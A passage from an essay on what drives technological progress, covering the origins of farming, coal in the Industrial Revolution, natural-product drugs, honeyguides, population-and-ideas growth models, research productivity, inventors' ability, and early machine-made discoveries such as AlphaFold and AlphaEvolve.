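Nobody farmed during an earlier warm period about 130,000 years ago, either. Richerson and colleagues suggested that its climate may have been less stable than ours, although the evidence conflicts. They also thought it very likely that people then were not yet cognitively or culturally capable of farming. If so, better minds may have helped make farming possible, but this explanation assumes that modern behaviour appeared late, an assumption that African archaeology has made harder to defend.

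"Impossible" may also be too strong a word for farming during the ice age. *The Origin of Cultivation and Proto-Weeds, Long Before Neolithic Farming* (Snir, Nadel and colleagues, 2015) describes Ohalo II, a camp by the Sea of Galilee where people lived year-round about 23,000 years ago, at the height of the ice age. The roughly 150,000 seeds and fruits found there included 13 kinds of plant that are now weeds, many of them common in crop fields. Of 320 fragments of barley ears, 36% had the rough scars typical of domesticated plants, and archaeologists usually take more than 10% as a sign of domestication. Flint blades from the site had the polish that comes from cutting cereals.

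Snir and colleagues suggest that people were trying out cultivation on small plots, though they don't claim that the barley was domesticated. The weeds could also have grown among wild cereals that people gathered but didn't plant. Even if people did sow the barley, there is no evidence that anyone nearby kept growing it afterwards. That is roughly what Richerson and colleagues would predict, since they argue that ice-age people could start cultivating plants but couldn't get far with it.

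Farming is called "mandatory" because farmers can feed more people from the same land, so over time they outnumber foragers and push them out or convert them to farming. But this could take a very long time. The peoples of California and Australia were still foraging when Europeans arrived, even though much of western North America resembles the Near East ecologically. A suitable climate was therefore necessary for farming but not enough to produce it.

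### Did harsher seasons start it?

A stable climate removed an obstacle to farming but does not explain why people took it up. The economist Matranga (2024), in *The Ant and the Grasshopper*, proposed that stronger seasons pushed foragers into farming by leading them to settle down and store food. Slow changes in the Earth's tilt and orbit had been increasing the contrast between summer and winter. By 12,000 years ago, sunlight in the Northern Hemisphere varied more over the year than at any time in the previous 50,000 years.

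In his model, a band can spend July on a hill and December in a valley. The hill supplies 1 + *s* units of food in July and 1 − *s* in December, where *s* is the strength of the seasons. The valley has nothing in July but *g* more than the hill in December. A band that moves therefore eats 1 + *s* and then 1 − *s* + *g*, while one that stays on the hill and stores its surplus eats 1 in each month. Because going hungry hurts more than a feast helps, Matranga assumes that the band prefers whichever plan gives the larger product of the two months' food. It settles if

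(1 + *s*)(1 − *s* + *g*) < 1

When *g* is 0.2, mild seasons (*s* = 0.3) give a product of 1.3 × 0.9 = 1.17, and the band keeps moving. Harsh seasons (*s* = 0.7) give 1.7 × 0.5 = 0.85, and the band settles, although movers eat 2.2 units in total and settlers only 2. Living beside a granary all year makes it much easier for people to sow and tend the same ground.

The model helps explain why people accepted a change that seems to have left them worse fed. In the central Ohio Valley, foragers averaged 165 centimetres in height and had about 11 Harris lines each, which are marks that form in a child's bones when growth stops and then catches up. Early farmers there ate less and were about three centimetres shorter, but they starved less often and averaged only four lines.

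Matranga tested the theory across the world by dividing the land into a grid and combining a simulation of past climate with the dates when farming appeared. In his preferred estimate, an extra 8°C difference between summer and winter is associated with farming starting about 1,500 years earlier. He also checked four predictions against the archaeology of seven independent origins of farming, and they held in 22 of the 28 cases. The failures include Mexico and eastern North America, where people grew crops before they settled, although the theory predicts that they would settle first.

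Seven inventions are also very few for a statistical test. Mishra and Tol (2026), in *Climate change, sea level rise, and the agricultural revolution*, repeated the analysis with a second climate reconstruction and got similar estimates. The link between seasonal variation in temperature and the date at which a place took up farming was robust. The link with the invention of farming was no longer statistically significant once they used a method better suited to so few events. They also found that denser populations were more likely to invent farming, but the effect was weak and the population figures are themselves reconstructions. The most important factor in taking up farming was having a neighbour who already farmed, which raised the odds about tenfold.

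Some archaeologists doubt that hardship led people to start farming. People in northeast China settled and began to cultivate plants in times of plenty, according to *Sedentism and plant cultivation in northeast China emerged during affluent conditions*. That need not contradict Matranga, whose model depends on how food varies within the year, not on how much there is overall. *Unravelling domestication* rejects any "single-lever" explanation, because people began farming in places as different as tropical forests, deserts and high mountains. I think the seasonal theory plausibly explains why farming spread faster in some places than in others, but it is still unproven as an explanation of who invented it.

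After the first farms, climate seems to have mattered much less. Mishra and Tol estimate that the area with a climate people had shown they could farm in grew from about 5 million square kilometres in 9000 BCE to 125 million by the year 0. As in the toy model of ability and knowledge, each cause's share depends on the order in which the causes are counted, so they averaged over all 24 orders of four causes. Changes in climate accounted for 0.8% of the growth and rising seas for −3.1%. They credit everything else to better techniques. That somewhat overstates the role of techniques, because the area also grows when farmers reach a new region where the old methods would have worked. But it would take a very large error to make climate the main reason farming spread so widely.

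### Muscle and land

Farming gave people a new source of power as well as food. Vaclav Smil's *Energy and Civilization* (2017) puts the useful power of a person working steadily at under 100 watts, and that of a good horse at 500 or more. One person with a horse could therefore do the work of several people. Animals supplied the muscle, but people had to breed and train them and design the yoke, harness and plough.

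Large animals suitable for domestication were unevenly distributed. In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), Jared Diamond counted 14 species of large mammal that people domesticated before the twentieth century, and the wild ancestors of 13 of them came from Eurasia and North Africa. The exception was the ancestor of the llama, which lived in the Andes. A llama can carry a modest load but can't pull a plough. Potters in ancient Mexico made small animal figures with working wheels, yet no one there is known to have built a cart. A shortage of animals to pull one is a good explanation, though not a complete one, since people can push a wheelbarrow themselves. Horses had lived in the Americas until the end of the ice age, and hunters may have helped to wipe them out.

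Feeding a horse takes several acres, which can't also grow wheat or firewood. The historian E. A. Wrigley centred his account of industrial growth on this competition for land. In *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution* (2010), he calls societies before coal "organic economies". Nearly all their heat and power came from recently grown plants: wood for fires, fodder for animals and food for workers. Most of their raw materials, such as wool, leather and timber, also came from the land. Farmers could improve yields, but an industry that expanded took land from other uses. Wrigley thought this limited growth however inventive people were.

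### A forest larger than England

Coal is also stored plant growth, but from hundreds of millions of years ago, so burning it takes up hardly any land. Wrigley compared England's coal with the woodland that would have given the same heat. A ton of coal gives about as much heat as two tons of dry wood, which is about what an acre of managed woodland yields in a year. Each ton of coal therefore replaces a year's growth on one acre of woodland, and England has about 32 million acres of land in total.

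| | Coal mined in England (million tons a year) | Woodland needed (million acres) | Share of England's land |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 13% |
| 1800 | 11.2 | 11.2 | 35% |
| 1850 | 48.1 | 48.1 | 150% |

By 1850, replacing England's coal with wood would have required woodland one and a half times the size of England. Without coal, the English would never have burned that much wood, because its price would have risen long before. They might have imported timber, built more waterwheels, or made much less iron and glass, but it is hard to see how they could have reached anything like the output of 1850.

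Coal alone does not explain why England industrialised when it did, because people had been using it for centuries. The Romans burned it in Britain, Chinese ironmakers used it on a large scale in the eleventh century, and ships were carrying it from the Tyne to London in the thirteenth. Robert Allen, in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009), explains the delay by prices and techniques. London grew quickly after about 1550 and firewood became expensive, so builders learned to design houses with grates and chimneys that burned coal without filling the rooms with smoke. Miners followed the seams deeper and their pits flooded. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 could pump out the water, but the early engines burned around 45 pounds of coal for each horsepower-hour, so they were economical mainly at the pithead, where coal cost almost nothing. By the end of the century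 James Watt's engines needed less than 10 pounds, and a mill far from any mine could afford one.

Ingenuity matters in Allen's argument, but its reward depends on geology and wages. An equally clever engineer in a country with cheap labour and expensive fuel would have had little reason to develop Newcomen's engine. Gregory Clark and David Jacks give coal a smaller role in *Coal and the Industrial Revolution, 1700–1869* (2007). They argue that mines in north-east England could have produced far more coal earlier without much higher costs, and that output rose because demand did.

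Coal can't explain how England changed between 1500 and 1800, because it was under the ground the whole time, while techniques and prices changed. But it may well explain why England differed from an equally skilled country with no coal within reach.

### Designs that people found

Unlike coal, the substances that living things make have often been shaped by natural selection to do a job. In 1928 Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist in London, noticed that a mould had killed the bacteria around it on a dish. The mould made penicillin, which stops bacteria from building their cell walls. Human cells don't have such walls, which is a large part of why the drug is safe for most patients. Fleming didn't need to know any of this to see that something useful was happening.

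He did not develop a usable drug, however. Howard Florey, Ernst Chain, Norman Heatley and others at Oxford purified penicillin and tested it about 12 years later. American researchers then found a more productive mould on a cantaloupe and used X-rays and ultraviolet light to create mutants that made even more penicillin. Selman Waksman's laboratory at Rutgers University searched for antibiotics systematically instead of relying on chance, testing soil microbes one after another. In 1943 Waksman's student Albert Schatz isolated streptomycin, the first antibiotic that worked against tuberculosis.

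David Newman and Gordon Cragg have tried to measure how much of medicine comes from other species. *Natural Products as Sources of New Drugs over the Nearly Four Decades from 01/1981 to 09/2019* (2020) classifies 1,881 newly approved drugs by origin.

| Origin | Drugs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Natural product, unaltered, or a plant mixture | 85 | 4.5% |
| Modified natural product | 356 | 18.9% |
| Synthetic, with its active part copied from a natural product | 272 | 14.5% |
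| Synthetic, imitating how a natural substance acts | 217 | 11.5% |
| Other synthetic drugs | 463 | 24.6% |
| Large biological molecules, such as proteins | 346 | 18.4% |
| Vaccines | 142 | 7.5% |

The first two rows give a strict answer of 23%. Including synthetic drugs with a copied active part raises it to 38%, and including the imitations raises it to about half. Even that may be too low, since many of the large biological molecules are versions of proteins that the human body already makes. But medicine is an unusually favourable case, because doctors need to kill microbes and microbes have been poisoning one another for billions of years. Other technologies, such as the printing press, met no need that other organisms had.

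Gene editing shows how much design work people can avoid by borrowing from other species. Many bacteria keep fragments of DNA from viruses that have attacked them and use copies to guide an enzyme that cuts matching DNA. One such enzyme, Cas9, is a chain of 1,368 amino acids. Each can be any of 20 kinds, so there are 20¹³⁶⁸, or about 10¹⁷⁸⁰, possible chains of that length. No chemist in 2012 could have designed Cas9 from scratch. Natural selection didn't try every possible chain, but it could preserve small improvements across an enormous number of bacteria.

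The scientists' contribution was to understand what they had found and put it to a new use. Japanese researchers noticed the strange repeated DNA in 1987 without knowing what it was for, and it took about twenty years to establish that it defended bacteria against viruses. In 2012 Emmanuelle Charpentier, Jennifer Doudna and their colleagues combined the enzyme's two guide molecules into one and showed that they could direct the enzyme to cut a DNA sequence of their choice. The enzyme, which natural selection produced, is a plain exception to the claim that human brains produced all our technology, but the editing tool that people made from it is not.

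### A bird that finds honey

The greater honeyguide, a small African bird, contributes its knowledge of where bees nest, unlike moulds and bacteria, which have no brains, and horses, which mostly supplied muscle. The bird eats beeswax but has trouble getting into a nest full of stinging bees. People can calm the bees with smoke and open the tree with an axe, but they have trouble finding the nest. The bird chatters to attract a honey-hunter, who follows it from tree to tree towards the bees.

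In *Reciprocal signaling in honeyguide-human mutualism* (2016), Claire Spottiswoode, Keith Begg and Colleen Begg tested whether honeyguides also respond to people. Yao honey-hunters in northern Mozambique summon the birds with a loud trill followed by a grunt. When the researchers played recordings of this call while walking through the bush, a honeyguide guided them on about 66% of walks, compared with about 33% when they played other sounds. The call also raised the chance that a bird showed them a bees' nest from about 16% to 54%.

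The call is a local custom, and Hadza hunters in Tanzania use a whistle instead. In *Culturally determined interspecies communication between humans and honeyguides* (2023), Spottiswoode and Brian Wood played both signals in both countries. Birds in Tanzania were more than three times as likely to cooperate after the Hadza whistle as after the Yao call, while birds in Mozambique were nearly twice as likely to respond to the Yao call. The birds probably learn the local signal from experience. They can't learn it from their parents, because honeyguides lay their eggs in other birds' nests.

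Wood and colleagues estimated in 2014 that the Hadza got 8 to 10% of their food with honeyguides' help. They also saw hunters bury or burn the leftover wax to keep the bird hungry so that it would guide them again. The food matters to the Hadza, but honeyguides have had little effect on the rest of human technology, and as far as anyone knows, the birds' guiding has not improved over the generations. Even so, the hunters' socially learned technique works only because a bird has learned its part too, so human brains did not produce all of it.

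## Why has progress sped up while brains have stayed much the same?

Human brains have changed little in size for about 300,000 years and little in shape for about 35,000, yet progress has kept getting faster. Population is a rough measure of progress before records began, since people who could get more food from the land raised more children. By the usual estimates, world population grew by less than 0.001% a year until 10,000 BCE, by about 0.04% a year from then until the year 1, and by about 0.07% a year over the next sixteen centuries. A constant level of ability could explain a steady growth rate, but not one that keeps rising. Many economists think the number of people explains the acceleration.

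### More people, more ideas

Economists call ideas "nonrival" because one person can use an idea without keeping it from anyone else. Many farmers can use the same harness design at once, even though they can't all use the same horse. If every person has the same small chance of thinking of something useful, ten times as many people will have ten times as many useful ideas, and everyone can use all of them.

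The American economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, built a model on this thought. Let *A* be the level of technology, *p* the population, and *g* how inventive the average person is. Then

growth rate of technology = *g* × *p*

Kremer combined this with Thomas Malthus's idea that technology limits population. Land is fixed, so doubling the number of farmers less than doubles the harvest. If land's share of output is a third, which Kremer considered a generous estimate, income per person is proportional to *A* divided by the cube root of *p*. When technology improves, people briefly have more to eat, more of their children survive, and numbers rise until income is back where it began. For income to stay the same, *A* has to rise in step with the cube root of *p*, so a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports about 3% more people. Therefore

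growth rate of population = 3 × *g* × *p*

The larger the population, the faster it grows. If a population of 5 million grows by 0.01% a year, one of 50 million will grow by 0.1% and one of 500 million by 1%. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Starting from 5 million, the first would take 5,000 years, the second 2,500 and the third 1,250, and the population would become infinite after 10,000 years. In 1960 the engineer Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to past populations and announced, presumably as a joke, that the world's population would reach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026.

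Malthus's half of the model has some support. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, compared countries before industrialisation and found that places with better land or technology had denser populations but were not noticeably richer.

The next table compares Kremer's figures for world population with the simplest version of his prediction, in which growth rises by 0.52 percentage points for every billion people. He estimated the 0.52 from the same data.

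| Year | Population (millions) | Estimated growth (% a year) | Predicted growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5000 BCE | 5 | 0.034 | 0.003 |
| 1000 BCE | 50 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| 1 CE | 170 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8 | 2.3 |

The fit is impressive from 1500 to 1900 but poor in the two oldest rows, where population grew at least five times as fast as predicted. These errors barely affect a statistical fit because the ancient growth rates were all tiny. Kremer suggested two possible explanations: people in early history were still spreading into new land, or they were still evolving.

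Ability enters the model through *g*, which stays constant throughout. Progress speeds up anyway, so the model answers the question of how it could do so without any change in brains. But the model doesn't make ability unimportant. Doubling *g* has the same effect on the growth of technology as doubling the population, and a species half as inventive would take twice as long to get from 5 million people to 5 billion. (In Henrich's model of lost skills, by contrast, population counts only through its logarithm.)

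### Five separate histories

When the ice age ended, rising seas separated the peoples of the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, which is small and near Tasmania. If more people produce more ideas, and each region began with about the same number of people per square kilometre, the largest region should have progressed fastest. Kremer compared the regions as they were around 1500.

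| | Land (million km²) | People (millions) | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.001 to 0.005 | 0.018 to 0.074 |
| Flinders Island | Under 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

In Kremer's ranking, the order of the regions by technology exactly matched their order by land area. The Americas had cities, farms and elaborate calendars, mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering, and Tasmanians did the same with fewer tools. The last people on Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If population had nothing to do with technology, the chance of the four regions that stayed inhabited falling into this order would be 1 in 24 (4 × 3 × 2 × 1 possible orders), or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

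Those odds compare Kremer's theory only with pure luck, which is a weak test. Larger landmasses have more of almost everything, including animals worth domesticating, and any advantage that grows with area would give the same ranking. Five cases, one of them a single small island, are too few to separate these explanations statistically. Kremer also worked out the population densities his model implied. The result was about right for Australia, but for the Americas it was less than a sixth of the density he recorded, even though his figure of 14 million people there is already at the low end of historians' estimates.

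He also cited ancient Britain and Japan as places that fell behind once the sea separated them from the mainland. Farming did reach Britain with immigrants from Europe. Japan is a bad example, because foragers there made some of the world's earliest pottery more than 12,000 years ago.

### One curve or several

Nobody counted the people of 5000 BCE. Kremer took his population figures for 10,000 BCE to 1900 mainly from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose numbers before 200 BCE rest on archaeology and comparisons with recent peoples. For earlier dates he used three estimates Edward Deevey published in 1960. Other long series provide little independent check on these figures. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a research note for the book *What We Owe the Future*, points out that Angus Maddison's well-known figures rely heavily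 on McEvedy and Jones for all dates before 1500, and that Brad De Long based his world output series on Kremer's populations. The economic historian Timothy Guinnane titled his 2023 article on such data *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World for the Past Two Thousand Years*.

Kremer had a partial answer. If historians accidentally underestimate one century's population, they will overestimate growth over the following century. A small population will then seem to have grown quickly, which is the opposite of what he predicted, so random errors make his pattern harder to find. Errors that several historians share are more worrying, because a historian who fills a gap with a smooth curve has assumed how growth behaved.

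David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, objected to the statistics as well. Kremer's method adds a separate random error to each period, but a real plague or invention affects later periods too. Roodman's model lets such shocks carry forward. When he applied it to world output since 10,000 BCE, he still found that growth speeds up with size, but less steeply than Kremer had. An economy ten times larger grows about three and a half times as fast, rather than ten times. The two results aren't strictly comparable, since Kremer studied population. Roodman's curve also goes to infinity, most probably around 2047. He takes this as a sign that the world economy is unstable, not as a literal forecast.

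Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) divided much the same data into a few separate periods, each with a steady growth rate. The doubling times that Bostrom cites for hunting, farming and industry come from this work. Hanson rejected Deevey's estimates as forty-year-old speculation and used genetic evidence for the earliest populations. A sum of four terms, each growing at a steady rate, missed the data by 1.8% on average, while the best single accelerating curve missed by 10% and reached infinity in 2004. However, Hanson's sum has eight adjustable numbers and a simple accelerating curve has about three, so his version was bound to fit more closely.

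His theory can also be checked against growth since then. His preferred model implied that the world was halfway through a slow change to an economy that doubles every 6.3 years. According to Roodman, world output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019.

How much credit population size deserves for faster progress depends on whether growth followed one curve or several regimes. If Kremer is right, each additional person sped up progress a little. If Hanson is right, rare shifts to a new way of living mattered far more, and people in the long stretches between them added to the economy without changing how fast it grew. Population still has a role in Hanson's account, because he suggests that an economy might need to reach a certain size before a new regime becomes possible, or that a larger economy has more chances to produce one. There have been only two big transitions since farming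 began, including the start of farming itself, and that is too few to settle the matter. Kremer's own tests are ambiguous. He found no break around 1800 in his full series, but did find one when he left out the years after 1960.

### The pattern stops

World population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and has since fallen to about 1%. Kremer's simple formula would give about 4% for the nearly eight billion people alive in 2019.

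Kremer expected something like this. In his formula, population adjusts to new technology at once, but parents can raise only so many children. When technology improves faster than families can grow, income per person rises. As families get richer, they have more surviving children up to a point and then fewer, perhaps because parents' time has become more valuable and schooling more worthwhile. The average woman had about five children in the early 1950s and about two and a half in the late 2010s. So Malthus's half of the model failed because technology had improved faster than population could grow.

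The other half, in which more people produce more ideas, should have kept working, but the growth rate of technology has not risen in step with population. World population has more than tripled since 1950, which should have tripled that growth rate too. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, with little change.

### More researchers for each gain

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, explain the steady rate with a simple identity:

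economic growth = research productivity × number of researchers

In "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", Bloom and colleagues' best example of falling research productivity is the computer chip. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then. The 2017 version of the paper also estimates that research effort across the American economy rose 23-fold after the 1930s while research productivity fell 41-fold, so growth slowed somewhat despite the extra effort. Bloom and colleagues found similar declines in the productivity of research on crop yields, cancer and heart disease.

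An "idea" in these calculations is whatever raises productivity by a fixed percentage. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title would have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Measured in transistors instead, chip researchers became vastly more productive. Twenty doublings multiply the number of transistors by about a million, so the latest doubling added about a million times as many as one in the early 1970s, with 18 times the research effort.

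*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) disputes the finding more directly. It followed the patents of all American firms over 45 years and found that firms were getting more patents for each unit of research. Patents also remained about as reliably linked to higher productivity, but the growth that remained after accounting for patents fell. The Asterisk article *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell. Patents are a doubtful measure of ideas, though, since firms can learn to file more of them without inventing more.

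The economist Charles Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, puts falling research productivity into a model. In its simplest form,

growth rate of ideas = researchers / *A*^β

where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 0 this is Kremer's equation, and a fixed number of researchers can keep growth going forever. Jones estimates β at about 3 for the American economy. Each time technology doubles, it then takes 2³ = 8 times as many researchers to keep growth at the same rate. In the long run, growth can continue only as long as the number of researchers keeps rising, which ultimately requires a growing population.

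By Jones's accounting, however, population growth supplied only about 20% of American economic growth since 1950. The rest came from longer schooling, a larger share of people working in research, and a better match between people and jobs. None of these can rise indefinitely, so Jones expects growth to slow unless something replaces them. The match between people and jobs improved as barriers to entering professions fell. In *The Allocation of Talent and U.S. Economic Growth* (2019), Chang-Tai Hsieh, Jones and two colleagues report that white men made up 94% of American doctors and lawyers in 1960 and 62% in 2010. They attribute between 20 and 40% of the growth in output per person over that period to the fall of such barriers, which put existing ability to better use without anyone becoming more intelligent.

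Jones's model also gives a rough estimate of how much extra ability would add. Suppose every researcher became permanently twice as productive. Growth would speed up for a time and then return to its old rate, because researchers would reach the harder ideas sooner. With β at 3, technology would end up 2^(1/3) = 1.26 times as high as otherwise. For computer chips, where Jones puts β at about 0.2, the figure is 2⁵, or 32 times. With β at 0, growth would stay twice as fast permanently, so the gain would have no limit. The value of ability therefore depends heavily on how fast a field runs out of easy discoveries. The calculation also treats one researcher who is twice as productive as equal to two ordinary ones, so it ignores the possibility that one person could make a discovery that no number of others would.

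### Rules that reward invention

Population size can't explain why some places use ideas so much better than others. Belgium has far fewer people than the Democratic Republic of Congo and is far richer, although both can in principle use the same inventions. Kremer attributed the difference to education and institutions, and thought that over a few centuries these might affect a country's inventiveness more than its population does.

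Korea is the clearest example of how institutions affect prosperity. In 1945 it was one country with one language and a shared history. The Bank of Korea now puts income per person in the South at more than twenty times that in the North, and nobody attributes the gap to better brains in the South. *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2001), by Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson, argues that institutions also explain differences in wealth among former colonies. Where disease killed European settlers, colonists tended to set up regimes to extract wealth. Where settlers survived, they demanded secure property and limits on government, and those places are richer today. David Albouy later objected that 36 of the 64 countries in the study had been assigned death rates from other countries. Settlers also brought their schooling, which could account for some of the difference.

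Institutions may also have helped to start modern growth. In *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, Jones (1999) simulated the long history of population and ideas and found that feedback between them was not enough to match the timing of the take-off. The most important change in his simulation was a rise in the share of output that inventors received. Nobody has records of that share for most of history, so the simulation only suggests what could have happened. Its result fits the experience of Korea, where equally able people produced very different amounts under different rules.

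### Do abler people add more?

This evidence doesn't show what happens when ability itself varies. To find out, we need to compare people who lived at the same time and under similar rules but differed in how well they could solve problems.

*Invisible Geniuses* (2020), by Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule, followed the later careers of people who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. In this contest, teenagers from many countries attempt six very hard problems worth a total of 42 points. Each extra point was associated with 2.6% more mathematical publications in later life and 4.5% more citations. A ten-point lead would therefore be associated with about 55% more citations (1.045¹⁰ ≈ 1.55), even within this exceptional group. Gold medalists were fifty times as likely to receive a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, as people with doctorates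 from the top ten mathematics departments.

To test whether high scorers did well because a medal brought them opportunities, Agarwal and Gaule compared people just above and just below the cut-off for one. The medal itself seemed to make little difference. They also found that competitors from poor countries published about a third less than equally good competitors from rich ones. Talent mattered, and so did what happened to talented people afterwards. Individual ability probably matters more in mathematics than in almost any other field, since mathematics needs no laboratory and a proof doesn't have to sell.

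In *Human Capital and Industrialization* (2015), Mara Squicciarini and Nico Voigtländer looked for a similar effect on a whole economy. The *Encyclopédie*, which Denis Diderot began to publish in 1751, contained detailed accounts of crafts and machines, and surviving lists record about 7,000 French subscribers to a cheaper edition of the late 1770s. Squicciarini and Voigtländer showed that cities with more subscribers per head grew faster once French industry took off, but not before. Literacy was associated with existing wealth but did not predict growth. By the 1840s, firms in the newer industries were more productive in places that had had many subscribers.

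This suggests that a small group of well-informed people can matter more than the average. It doesn't show that they were more intelligent. Subscribers had money, education and an interest in machines, but no one tested their intelligence. In a city full of merchants, ambition might have led them both to buy the books and to build the factories, although the study controlled for several measures of earlier wealth.

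Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues linked American patents to tax records in *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (2019). Children who did very well in mathematics at about age eight were much more likely to hold a patent as adults, but mainly if their parents were well off. Children from the richest 1% of families became inventors ten times as often as those from the poorer half, and early test scores explained less than a third of the gap. Girls who grew up near women inventors in a particular field were more likely to invent in that field. Bell and colleagues calculated that America would have four times as many inventors if everyone invented at the rate of white men from well-off families.

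In *The Social Origins of Inventors* (2017), Philippe Aghion and colleagues used Finnish conscripts' intelligence test scores and found that men with higher scores were more likely to invent. The link held between brothers, who grow up in the same home, so family wealth can't explain it. A father's income mattered much less once they accounted for the son's score and the parents' education. Finland offers nearly everyone good free schooling, which may be why ability counted for more there than in the United States.

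### Discoveries made more than once

Even if talented people produce more, the world might lose little without any one of them. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz each developed calculus, Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace each thought of natural selection, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers on the telephone at the patent office on the same day in 1876. Ogburn and Thomas thought it unlikely that inborn ability had changed much over the centuries. But the stock of earlier inventions from which people could make new ones had grown.

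Robert Merton, another American sociologist, studied 264 cases of multiple discovery with Elinor Barber. In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), he reported that 179 involved two discoverers, 51 involved three, and the rest involved more. He argued that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science and looks rarer than it is because people who learn that somebody has beaten them usually drop the work.

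A list of multiple discoveries leaves out single ones, but its ratio of triples to pairs hints at how common they are. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), Derek de Solla Price compared scientists to people picking apples blindfolded, so that some apples attract two or three hands and others none. If discoveries work like this, Merton's ratio of triples to pairs implies an average of about 0.85 discoverers for each discovery within reach. By chance, 43% of these discoveries would then have no discoverer, 36% would have one and 21% would have two or more. On those figures, nearly two thirds of the discoveries people did make had a single discoverer, and would have come later without that person. The estimate assumes that all discoveries are equally easy, which they aren't, and it ignores work that scientists dropped after someone else made the discovery first.

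Simultaneous discovery is also better evidence that individuals are replaceable than that ability is unimportant. Leibniz, who developed calculus independently of Newton, was an exceptional mathematician too. If both had died young, someone else would probably have worked out calculus, but that person would have needed to be very good at mathematics. Merton himself did not think multiple discovery made genius an illusion. He thought a genius does alone what would otherwise take many people. He counted 32 multiple discoveries in which the physicist Lord Kelvin had a part, and it took 30 other scientists, several of them famous, to make the same discoveries.

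In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Pierre Azoulay and colleagues examined the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. Afterwards, the scientists' collaborators published much less in those fields, while outsiders published about 8% more, and the outsiders' papers drew unusually many citations. These outsiders had been ready to do important work and had perhaps held back.

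A discovery made far ahead of its time can contribute little until others catch up. Mendel published his experiments on peas in 1866, and hardly anyone saw their importance. In 1900 three botanists reported similar results within a few months, and found his paper when they looked through earlier work. By then biologists had seen chromosomes divide and were looking for a theory of heredity, so genetics began with the botanists' work, 34 years after Mendel published its basic rules.

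## Have machines already produced advances of their own?

Yudkowsky's claim that human brains produced all progress had a few small exceptions even in 2007. In 1996 a theorem-proving program at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois solved the Robbins problem, an algebra question that mathematicians had failed to answer since the 1930s. William McCune wrote the program, which ran for about eight days and produced a proof short enough for people to check. In 2006 NASA launched small satellites with an antenna that looked like a bent paper clip. A program created the shape by varying designs at random, simulating each one and keeping the better ones.

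Several parties can contribute to one discovery, so it helps to ask who chose the problem, who found the solution, who checked it, and whether people would soon have found it anyway. In the Robbins case, people chose the problem and checked the proof, but the program found it. Sixty years of failed attempts suggest that nobody was about to find it by hand.

AlphaFold, from the Google laboratory DeepMind, was a much larger contribution. In 2020 it predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratories could measure them, and two of its makers shared the 2024 Nobel prize in chemistry. Biologists had set the problem decades earlier and had measured the roughly 170,000 structures AlphaFold learned from. They could have measured almost any one of the 200 million structures it has since predicted, but far from all of them. DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) had a language model write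 short programs, scored them automatically, and gave the best ones back to the model to improve. It found a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line. The largest set known before had 496.

AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in 2025, applies the same method to longer programs. Alexander Novikov and colleagues tried it on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer in about three quarters of them and improved on it in about a fifth. One improvement was in multiplying two 4 × 4 grids of numbers, which takes 64 multiplications by the school method and 49 by a method the German mathematician Volker Strassen published in 1969. AlphaEvolve found a way to do it in 48. A computer can treat a larger grid as blocks within blocks, so the reduction compounds. A grid with 4,096 rows and columns has six levels of blocks and needs about 12% fewer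 multiplications, since (48/49)⁶ ≈ 0.88.

AlphaEvolve improves programs much as people improved bows, by producing variants and keeping the better ones, except that a language model proposes changes that are much better than random ones. People chose each problem and wrote the program that scored the answers, so this approach works only where a computer can do the scoring. People also learned from what AlphaEvolve found. One method it discovered needed complex numbers, and within weeks Jean-Guillaume Dumas and two colleagues published one that did not.

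### Ten thousand agents and a fluid

Much bigger claims followed in 2026. An internal model at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, solved a problem the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used one of its models to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, according to Smithsonian Magazine. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem.

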